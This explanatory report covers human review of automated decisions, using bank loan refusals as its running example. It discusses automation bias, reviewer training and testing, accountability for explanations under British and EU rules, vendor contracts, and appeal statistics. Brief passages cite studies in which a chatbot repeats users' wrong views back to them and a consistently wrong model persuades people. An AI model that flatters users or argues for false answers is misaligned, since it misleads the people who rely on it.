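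Automation distrust, which researchers often call algorithm aversion, is the tendency to disregard a system's output even when it is sound. A distrustful reviewer might approve the £6,000 because he thinks credit scores are nonsense and the woman seems responsible, even if the software had correctly found two other recent loans. She might then fall behind on all three loans. Distrust could also lead him to refuse her on a hunch that people don't last in new jobs, even if the bank had corrected the card balance and the new score passed comfortably.

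Expertise can push people towards either mistake. The radiologists followed bad suggestions, whereas *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A course that warns only about automation bias could therefore lead some reviewers to overturn sound decisions to prove that they think for themselves.

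### How professionals treat a system's advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". To represent job performance, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. To represent borrowing, they received money that tripled in value and chose how much to send back. The researchers trained models to predict the results. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

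Of these professionals, 460 decided without recommendations. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models equally often, but did not follow either very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the model throughout, so the researchers concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the advice did affect whom they chose. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair model showed no gender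 preference, and those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove nationality bias.

The warning achieved little, which is a problem for anyone planning a course. The professionals knew that one model could lead them to discriminate, but they gave its advice just as much weight. In later interviews and workshops, 13 of them asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well. They also tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The Commission's summary of EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

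That conclusion may be too pessimistic for reviewers who have a proper file. The professionals saw six facts about each stranger and had no documents to check, so the experiment measured how much they deferred to advice, not whether they could find a mistake. But HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports another study, from the University of Washington, in which 528 Americans screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices also mirrored the recommendations' racial bias, even when it was moderate.

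Reviewers may also follow advice selectively. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made decisions about teachers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904, gave the same result, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the expert.

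The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly through an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They could not test this explanation, but it implies that a detailed local example of failure may teach more than a general warning. The second experiment also gives managers a reason to check whose refusals a reviewer tends to accept, as well as how many he changes.

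### The call workers who caught wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from real work at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score between 1 and 20, calculated from public records about the family. When the predicted risk of a child having to leave home was high enough, the screen marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval.

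A technical fault made some of these scores wrong, often because a database query returned zero for a family that had a record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown for 11,802 reports up to December 2017. Workers sent investigators to 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but to only 57% of those marked by mistake.

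Workers did better when the score was too low. Among families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those who should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families with wrongly low scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

The workers may have judged the risk for themselves from the call and the family's records, without ever noticing that a score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access to information was important, and also point out that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not separate the two causes because they were analysing past records, not running an experiment. They ask whether staff who joined after the tool arrived would do as well.

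As a precaution, a bank could have new reviewers spend their first two weeks deciding old loan cases from the application, credit file and bank statements, without any score. They would then have a method of their own to fall back on when the software gave a wrong result.

### Whether training reduces over-reliance

Sceptics of training can point to a trial with physicians in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025 according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, then running the older model GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors among the suggestions for one group. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions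 scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning.

All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it, but it does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect them from wrong AI advice. Warnings can fail too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Using AI more often doesn't seem to help much either. In *Adjust for Trust*, weekly users of AI over-relied on its advice 29.9% of the time and monthly users 28.9%.

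Short courses can change some habits. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that training users in AI literacy and prompting made a chatbot less likely to repeat their wrong rankings back to them, but their mistakes still entered its answers in other ways. A reviewer who tells a chatbot that he is inclined to refuse, then asks it to check his reasoning, runs the same risk.

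The case for training is stronger when people find out whether they were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a language model. The model always argued for the wrong answer with some participants and for the right answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and the model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 48% and 38% respectively.

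The reviewer's task is harder than the one in this experiment. Participants had to learn whether to trust an adviser, whereas a reviewer has to find the mistakes of a system that is usually right. Feedback on ordinary cases might only make him more trusting. Participants whose model had been right four times in a row could still be persuaded to accept a false answer on the fifth question. His practice cases therefore need to include the errors his own system makes, and someone has to tell him after each case what he missed. His ordinary work won't give him this feedback, because the bank seldom learns what happened to the people it refused.

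The closest test of this kind of practice is a small, old study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), in which 24 people operated a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough to rule out mistakes. Nobody appears to have run a similar trial with staff who review loans or benefits, so an employer that adopts practice cases is making a reasonable choice without direct evidence that they work for such staff.

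Having reviewers commit to a view before they see the output is only a partial remedy. All participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered first, yet a consistently wrong model still persuaded some of them nearly half the time. An exploratory analysis of 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests one reason for the mixed results. Participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's, after accounting for which answer was right. Committing first may therefore lead confident reviewers to reject good advice as well as bad.

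Questions about the output's assumptions may help more. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people check AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Those given prompts about a plan's assumptions were the most accurate at telling whether it had errors. For a loan refusal, the trainer could ask, "Which facts would have to be true for this refusal to be right, and which of them have you checked?"

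Reviewers will still need practice as software improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues from a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters that people may put in less effort as a system becomes more accurate. A reviewer who sees one wrong refusal in 50 has more reason to stop looking than one who sees ten in 50, and gets less practice in recognising wrong refusals.

### A test with planted errors

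The most direct way to test a reviewer's competence is to give him cases with known answers. *Trust or Verify?*, the registered plan for a trial with doctors, uses this method to measure automation bias by inserting errors into some of the AI's recommendations. A bank could do the same with 30 closed loan cases, after removing names and other identifying details. Two senior reviewers would first each confirm independently that software had rightly refused all 30. They would then alter ten so that refusal became the wrong answer.

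The ten errors should cover all the abilities that the job requires:

- four errors in the data, such as a missed payment that belongs to a relative or a loan that appears twice
- three mistakes by the software, such as treating four-weekly wages as irregular
- three cases in which the data and score are right but the pattern doesn't fit, such as a low income during maternity leave.

Some of the 20 sound refusals should be tempting to change, such as one with a moving letter from an applicant who plainly can't afford the repayments. To check for selective adherence, the bank could include two files, far apart in the pile, with nearly the same finances but names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds.

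The reviewer reads each file, writes down a first view, then sees the score and gives a final decision with two sentences of reasons. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that agreement with an AI doesn't prove reliance, since the person may have reached the same answer independently. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and looking for changes from right to wrong. It suggests automation bias if the reviewer first wants to approve a wrongly refused applicant but refuses her after seeing her score, and distrust if he reverses a sound refusal and dismisses the score without being able to find a fault in it.

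The bank should separately report how many errors the reviewer caught and how many correct refusals he wrongly changed. A single score would be misleading, as the example of four hypothetical reviewers shows.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, out of 10 | Correct refusals wrongly changed, out of 20 | Right answers, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds every refusal | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Reverses every refusal | 10 | 20 | 10 |
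| Changes decisions selectively | 8 | 2 | 26 |
| Changes decisions too readily | 8 | 10 | 18 |

A reviewer who upholds every decision without reading it gets a higher overall mark than one who catches eight errors out of ten but changes too many sound decisions. Counting overrides would be no better as a measure. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, but the AI's advice had been correct in more than two-thirds of those trials.

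An error should count as caught only if the reviewer's reasons identify it. A reviewer who approves the maternity-leave applicant because he dislikes the scorecard is right only by luck, and he will approve unaffordable loans for the same reason.

The reviewer would not have to write decision letters, so each case would take about half an hour and the whole test two working days. That is a lot of time for a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches eight errors out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for his true rate runs from about 49% to 94%, which is far too wide to rank him against a colleague who caught seven. The test can still identify someone who catches only one or two. The bank can get a better estimate from the four invented appeals it plants in each reviewer's ordinary work every month. After a year, 36 catches out of 48 would give an interval of about 61% to 85%.

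No regulator has set a pass mark. The bank could use its best reviewers' test results as a guide, but it should set separate limits for missed errors and wrong changes because they cause different harms. A missed error leaves an applicant without a loan she should have had, while a wrong change may give someone a debt he can't repay. A hospital or benefits office would weigh these mistakes differently.

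After the test, the reviewer should see the answers and the page in each file that would have settled the case. The bank needs new cases for the next test, perhaps six months later, or it will only measure how well he remembers the old ones. If he finds all four data errors but misses the woman on maternity leave, he can keep handling disputes about facts while a senior colleague sits in on cases that depend on personal circumstances.

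## Who is responsible for explaining the decision

Even a well-trained reviewer can send a customer a false explanation if somebody else got the reasons wrong. Suppose a fault in a bank's software makes every refusal letter give the second most important factor as the main reason. The data team wrote the code, the call-centre employee read the reason out, and the reviewer repeated it in his letter. They all acted in good faith, but the customer was told that the main reason was her income when it was her card balance.

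The bank needs people to find and record the facts that led to a refusal, and people to explain them to the customer in words she can use. It also needs someone responsible for checking that explanations match what the system did, and for putting things right when they don't. Organisations usually staff the first two jobs, because otherwise no letters would go out. They can easily forget the checking, because a false reason isn't obvious from the letter.

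Each month, the bank could take a random sample of refusal letters, replace the fact given as the main reason in each with an ordinary value, and rerun the model. If the score barely changes, someone has to find out why. A sample of 50 letters is too small, because even if none is wrong, the true error rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence, or nearly 600 of the bank's 10,000 refusals a month. A sample of 300 with no errors would lower that limit to about 1%.

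### The roles in the British guidance

The guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute holds that everyone involved in a decision has a part in explaining it, and describes five main roles. (The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a government announcement.)

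The product manager decides at the start what explanations the system must be able to give, and stays responsible for the system until the organisation retires it. The development team collects the data, brings in experts such as doctors or economists, builds and tests the model, and extracts explanations from it. The team should prefer models that people can interpret. The implementer weighs the model's output alongside other evidence to reach a decision. Compliance staff, including the data protection officer, make sure that this work follows the law and the organisation's own rules. Senior management is responsible overall for ensuring that the system is explainable enough for the people it affects.

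Compliance staff and senior managers should get assurances from the product manager that the system provides suitable explanations. This is efficient, but the product manager is vouching for her own work, so the compliance team should run the monthly letter check itself.

The reasons also change as they pass from one role to the next. The development team may record that the applicant was using 97% of her card limit. The product manager's template turns this into "high card balance", and a call-centre employee shortens it to "affordability", which is a different reason. According to the guidance, each audience needs its own translation of the statistics, but the people translating can make mistakes that the data team never sees, so someone from that team should occasionally listen to calls.

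Software alone refused the woman's loan, so her case had no implementer. The list doesn't include a reviewer, but the ICO and the Turing Institute call it generic and expect organisations to add their own roles. For automated decisions, a bank would have to add at least the reviewer and the employee who takes the call. In a small organisation one person may fill several roles, so the owner of a three-person letting agency may have to do everything except build the model.

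### The policy owner and the record of explanations

The ICO's *Policies and procedures*, another chapter of the guidance, recommends a written policy whose owner has overall responsibility for the explainability of the organisation's AI-assisted decisions. The policy should describe each role and the reporting lines up to the owner. A written procedure sets out what the owner checks, how often, and how they record and sign off the results.

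The policy contains the rules and the reasons for them, while the procedures set out how staff should follow the rules. The bank's policy might require it to tell every refused applicant the main reason. Its procedures would specify which tool extracts that reason, who puts it into plain English and when the letter goes out. The ICO expects more detail where a decision has a greater impact or is more surprising. It also advises consulting the relevant staff on the draft. A call-centre employee, for example, would notice if the instruction to "refer the query to the technical team" didn't include a phone number.

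The data protection officer is usually a bad choice to be responsible for explaining decisions. The law makes this officer an adviser and monitor, and forbids other duties that create a conflict of interests. An officer who decided how the bank explains its refusals would have to assess her own decisions.

The ICO also wants a record of each explanation, for example with a reference number, a time stamp and a link to the text. To find a mismatch, a checker needs both this record of what the bank told the customer and the reviewer's file, which shows what the system did. A link to the letter isn't enough if the customer also telephoned. For refusal LR-20417, the record should include the reason the employee read out on 4 March and any correction the bank made later.

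ICO's *Documentation*, an older page of the guidance, adds that organisations should document who is responsible for explanations at each stage and how each version of the model differs from the last.

### How public bodies have assigned these roles

The ICO's *Internal AI Use Policy* (2025) sets out the regulator's own arrangements. The Director of Data owns the policy. A programme board approves uses of AI, logs its decisions and verifies compliance. Each tool has a Product Owner, who monitors its performance and must ensure that staff can pause it and tell the people affected. A Sponsor, probably a director or another senior leader, oversees regular reviews and the tool's retirement.

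The policy also requires a way to contest any decision involving AI, with redress where necessary, but it doesn't specify who hears the challenge or who writes the explanation. This omission matters less at the ICO than it would at a bank, because the policy generally restricts solely automated decisions to those without significant effects.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of a federal programme, or another person whom the head of the department names, responsible for giving affected people a meaningful explanation of how and why the department reached the decision. The same official must tell them how to challenge it. This puts the duty on the person who runs the benefit or permit scheme rather than the head of IT. If the software is proprietary, the official must also secure the government's right to access and test the software.

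British public bodies that use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard publish a record of each tool. Each record names a senior responsible owner and any outside supplier, and describes how people can appeal. A private lender has no such duty, but could publish the same details on one web page.

### When the deployer buys the system

According to the ICO, an organisation that buys an automated decision system is still primarily responsible for explaining its decisions to the people they affect. The ICO's 2026 draft on automated decisions also covers vendors' tools, and Mondaq expects the planned statutory code to cover them too. Inside Privacy reports that, for transparency in recruitment, the ICO wants employers to do more than give general information and refer to a third party's privacy policy.

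In data protection law, a company that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. LOTI and Shoosmiths note that the ICO can fine a controller for failing to supervise its processor. Naming the vendor as a controller in the contract won't necessarily protect the bank. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, a law firm's summary, reports the regulator's view that a company's actual role determines whether it is a controller or a processor. An indemnity may reimburse the bank for a fine, but it doesn't get the woman a loan or an explanation of the decision.

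The contract must therefore give the bank what it will need when a customer objects. The ICO's internal policy is a useful checklist for the documentation, which includes the system's general logic, training and test data, performance figures, earlier test results, known risks and intended use. The bank should also require notice of each new version and access to old ones so that it can rerun them. According to Hunton, the regulator warns companies against relying on vendors' high-level claims without examining the practices behind them.

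The bank must be able to export the record of each decision without asking the vendor, even after the contract ends. A British borrower can generally complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event, and by then the bank may have changed vendors.

The ICO wants vendors to provide enough training and support for staff to understand the model. But a vendor's trainer has a reason to make staff trust the product, so the contract should require the vendor to supply real cases that its system got wrong.

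Vendor help with contested cases needs a deadline and a price. A vendor that takes 20 working days to answer uses up almost all of the month the bank has to respond, so five working days would be a sensible limit. Charging per question gives the bank's managers a reason to limit questions. At £150 each, one question on each of 30 of the bank's 200 monthly reviews would cost £4,500 a month. A fixed fee that covers a generous number of questions avoids this problem.

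A large bank can negotiate such terms, but a letting agency will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Before signing, the agency can ask each vendor for a sample explanation of why a tenant was refused, and rule out those that can't produce one.

### What the EU AI Act requires of vendors and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides the work between the vendor, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Article 16, reproduced in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires providers to make sure that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. One of these, Article 13 in the text adopted in 2024, is to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight, and how to collect and interpret its logs. Where applicable, they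 must also cover the system's capacity to provide information that explains its output.

A vendor could supply all this without telling the bank why one applicant scored 548. Yet under Article 86 the bank, as deployer, must explain the main elements of that applicant's refusal, so the contract has to require the vendor to provide the information the bank needs to do so.

Article 26 requires deployers to use a high-risk AI system according to its instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*) and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Bluenote Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). They must also check that any input data they control are relevant and representative. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work (European Commission's *Article 26*). Deployers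 must also tell people when a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them (Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*).

Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is a short period for a lender. Banks subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with their other financial-services records (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*).

A deployer can also become a provider, for instance by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it. A bank that sold a vendor's score under its own brand could have to write the Article 13 instructions.

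None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that signs a contract for a system in early 2027 can therefore count only on what the contract provides.

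### A vendor that refuses to name its main factors

A vendor may give the bank only a score and call the factors behind it a trade secret. Under the ICO's draft, the bank must still understand the rules or factors behind an automated decision well enough to explain them. If it says its supplier won't disclose them, it is admitting that it doesn't meet this requirement. In the EU, the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling lets a company submit a claimed trade secret to a regulator or court, but that takes far longer than a month.

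Refusing to explain an automated decision is usually a commercial choice. ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions* reports on industry roundtables for the British guidance, where participants were generally confident that they had the technical ability to explain AI decisions but worried about cost, commercial sensitivity and people gaming the system. American lenders have long had to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision, so companies that sell credit scores there supply short reason codes with each score.

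The bank has several options, roughly in order of cost:

1. It can ask for less. The vendor may keep its formula and weights but name the main factors in each refusal, and show the rest to a few reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement.
2. It can test the system by submitting altered copies of an application and watching the score. Changing ten inputs one at a time takes 11 runs, including the original, but misses combinations. Some contracts forbid such testing.
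3. It can build a second model that imitates the vendor's and explain that one. The ICO accepts that a system without built-in explanations may need another model beside it.
4. It can let the software approve loans, and have staff decide every application it would refuse without relying on the score.
5. It can stop using the system and find another vendor.

The second model may give unreliable reasons for refusals even if it usually agrees with the vendor's system. Suppose the vendor's system refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the imitation agrees with it on 95% of the 1,000. All 50 disagreements could be among the people refused, so half of those people might receive reasons from a model that would have approved them. The bank should measure agreement only among the applicants the vendor's system refuses, and shouldn't send a letter when the two models differ.

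Having staff decide the refusals gives applicants genuine reasons, but at 40 minutes each, 10,000 refusals a month would occupy about 50 employees. A mortgage lender with 100 refusals a month could easily do this. The bank should instead ask the vendor for the factors in each case and test the answers. If the vendor will neither provide the factors nor allow testing, the bank should change vendors, because it can't honestly tell applicants the main reason they were refused.

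### Responsibilities in the loan case

The table shows who is responsible for each step at the bank. The chief operating officer is in charge of the policy on explanations, and the review team reports to her.

| Step | Who does it | Who answers for it | Who must be consulted | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the scoring software | Product manager | Chief operating officer | Data protection officer, data team, head of reviews | Contract, impact assessment, reasons for the choice |
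| Find the main reason for each refusal | Data team, with the vendor | Product manager | Experienced lenders | Inputs, model version, output, factors |
| Write and send the notice | Customer letters team | Product manager | Compliance team, call-centre staff | Copy of the notice and time sent |
| Take the woman's call | Call-centre employee | Call-centre manager | Review team, if no reason is on record | Her words, the reason given, time of the call |
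| Review the refusal and reply | Reviewer | Head of reviews | Vendor or credit agency, if the file is unclear | Evidence checked, decision, reasons, letter |
| Correct the old card balance | Data team | Product manager | Credit agency | Old and new entries, date of correction |
| Check that explanations are true | Compliance team | Chief operating officer | Data team, vendor | Sample, faults found, repairs |

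Only one role is responsible for each step, though several people may do the work. That role is never the vendor, because the bank can't transfer its duty to customers to another company. The call-centre manager is responsible for ensuring that the employee reads out the recorded reason and passes on the customer's challenge. If the recorded reason was false, the product manager is responsible, and the chief operating officer has to explain why the monthly check missed it.

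### The moral crumple zone

When an explanation turns out to be false, the bank may be tempted to blame the employee who was recorded giving it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

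One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a control room light indicated that it had closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve and not its position. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water, and many accounts blamed the accident on human error. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude had to take over in the dark.

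Elish studied how people explained a few famous accidents and did not measure how often this happens. A loan refusal is also very different from a plane crash. Horizon is a closer parallel, since the Post Office made sub-postmasters pay for shortfalls recorded by a system they couldn't inspect.

A reviewer who has eight minutes per case has little control over how well he can check a decision, but his name is on the letter. If a newspaper reports that he upheld an absurd refusal, the bank can announce that it has retrained him without mentioning the manager who set the caseload. A call-centre employee has even less control. He can't see the model, didn't write the reason on his screen, and may have three minutes to deal with a distressed caller.

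Before disciplining either of them, the bank should establish what he could see, what he had the power to change and how long he had. The records in the table help because they preserve what was on his screen, and they may also show that he is at fault. A reviewer who had the card statement open, 40 minutes to read it and authority to approve the loan should answer for ignoring it. Elish's idea doesn't excuse such a reviewer, because it is a reason to match blame to control.

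### One accountable executive or several

Britain has tried to make individual bank executives answer for what goes wrong. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, regulators can penalise her personally, but they have to show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had taken such steps.

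In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new banking platform that Sabis, a company in the same group, had built and would run. Many customers then couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. An executive who accepts a scoring vendor's assurances without testing them could face a similar penalty.

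The evidence that the regime changes behaviour is weaker. In the Authority's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual conduct, but this was the answer their regulator hoped for. Regulators have fined few senior managers, and Abarca's penalty came five years after the failure. Nobody seems to have tested whether customers get truer explanations when an executive is personally accountable.

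Supporters of shared responsibility argue that no executive understands the model, the letters and the call centre equally well. If only one person can be punished, her colleagues may stop worrying about explanations, and she may spend her time collecting documents to prove she took reasonable steps. In a 2022 discussion paper, the financial regulators asked whether a senior manager should be specifically responsible for AI. Most respondents thought the existing roles were sufficient.

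Sharing responsibility works badly when a problem falls between departments, as balancing queries did between the Post Office's helpline and Fujitsu. Someone has to be able to decide who should handle it. The bank should therefore make one executive responsible for the truth of its explanations, while everyone else keeps the separate duties in the table. She needs the power to hire reviewers, enforce the vendor's contract and switch off the software, or she will be blamed for failures she could not prevent.

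## Whether reviews correct wrong decisions

The executive who is responsible for the bank's explanations also needs to know whether its reviews correct wrong decisions. She will most likely receive the reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the bank changes. The bank can calculate this rate easily because it records every review, but the rate leaves out everyone who never asked for one.

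### Ten thousand refusals

Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 loans in one month, and a clearer notice has raised the number of appeals (requests for a human review) to 500. Suppose also that 800 of the refusals were wrong, meaning that the bank would have made those loans if it had had the right facts and applied its own rules properly.

| | Wrong refusals | Right refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
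| Refusals | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 160 | 340 | 500 |
| Reversals | 120 | 17 | 137 |

The reviewers reverse 137 of the 500 refusals they look at, or 27.4%. They reverse 75% of the wrong refusals that reach them and only 5% of the right ones. But they correct only 120 of all 800 wrong refusals, or 15%, because 640 of the people wrongly refused never appealed and another 40 appealed and lost.

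The figure is 15% because one in five of the wrongly refused people appealed and reviewers corrected 75% of their cases. Perfect reviewers would raise the figure only to 20%. If half of the wrongly refused people appealed, the existing reviewers would correct 37.5% of the wrong refusals, so the bank would gain more from a better notice and call centre than from better reviewers.

A reviewer could produce the same reversal rate without reading any files. If he reversed 27.4% of appeals at random, he would correct about 44 wrong refusals and overturn about 93 right ones, again a total of 137. The rate can also rise without reviewers correcting more errors. If a clearer explanation persuaded 200 of the rightly refused people not to appeal, the same reviewers would reverse 127 of 300 cases, or 42.3%, but would still correct 120 errors.

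The bank should therefore watch five measures together.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | Appeals divided by refusals | A low rate can mean good decisions or a contact point that nobody can find |
| Reversal rate | Reversals divided by appeals | It depends on who appeals, and it includes mistaken reversals |
| Share of errors corrected | Wrong refusals put right, divided by all wrong refusals | The bank has to estimate both numbers |
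| Time to answer | Days from the customer's first contact to the written answer, for the typical case and the slowest tenth | An average hides long waits, and a late start to the count hides delays in the call centre |
| Differences between groups | The other four measures, worked out for each group | Small groups give unstable figures |

Even when reviewers treat two groups alike, the share of wrong decisions corrected can differ because one group appeals less often. Suppose 400 of the 800 wrongly refused applicants are under 50 and 400 are older, and that 120 of the younger applicants appeal but only 40 of the older ones. If reviewers catch 75% of the errors appealed by each group, the bank corrects 90 of its mistakes about younger applicants (22.5%) and 30 of its mistakes about older ones (7.5%).

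### Appeals against American health insurers

Medicare Advantage insurers must report their appeals to the government. Almost all their members need prior authorisation (the insurer's approval before treatment) for some kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the American health policy organisation KFF, finds that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their representatives appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

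These percentages imply about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so insurers reversed roughly 9% of all their denials. Nobody knows what share of their mistakes this was. Appeals caught nearly all the errors if every unchallenged denial was right, but if those denials were as weak as the challenged ones, insurers would have reversed another 2.9 million on appeal. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

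A high reversal rate doesn't prove that the insurers' initial decisions were wrong given the information they had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. Even so, the patient waited longer for care that a doctor had ordered and the insurer eventually approved.

The rates also differ greatly between insurers. Kaiser's patients appealed against 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, while the insurer Centene overturned 95.5% of appealed denials. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may know better what the insurer will accept, but its appeal reviewers might also be stricter. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for far fewer services, patients and providers appealed against 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of first appeals. For certain medical equipment, they won 63.9%.

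These figures don't show whether a person or software made the original decision. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests, but they report totals for each government contract and don't separate automated denials from others. Even a doctor's name on a denial would not prove that a person made the decision, since Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches. The figures are evidence about appeals in general, and only indirectly about human review of automated decisions.

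Better data may follow. In 2026 the government is testing the collection of figures for each plan and service, and it expects to extend this to all plans in 2027. In January 2026 it also began a trial in six states using technologies such as AI to assess certain requests in traditional Medicare. If it publishes data on appeals from that trial separately, they will be closer to what a bank or regulator needs.

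Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers when appeals overturn too many of their denials. That might make insurers more careful when they first decide claims. But an insurer could also avoid the penalty by upholding more denials on appeal, which would leave patients worse off. A bank that gave its reviewers a target for the reversal rate would run the same risk.

### What platforms have to publish

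Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms in the EU to publish how many complaints they receive through their internal complaint systems, the median time they take to decide them and how many decisions they reverse. Unlike Medicare Advantage insurers, platforms must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated moderation.

A reader who knows the error rate can estimate how many mistakes the complaints missed. Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts in six months, and the platform reports that 3% of those removals, or 30,000, are wrong. Users complain about 40,000 removals and the platform reverses 9,000. Its reversal rate is 22.5%, but even if every reversal was justified, it has corrected only 30% of its mistakes.

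This works only if the platform measured its error rate by checking a random sample of removals. If it divided successful complaints by removals instead, it would report an error rate of 0.9% and appear to have corrected every mistake. Anyone comparing platforms should therefore first check how each one calculated its error rate. The complaint totals also include complaints about removals by human moderators, so they don't measure complaints about automated decisions alone.

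### What the ICO found in recruitment

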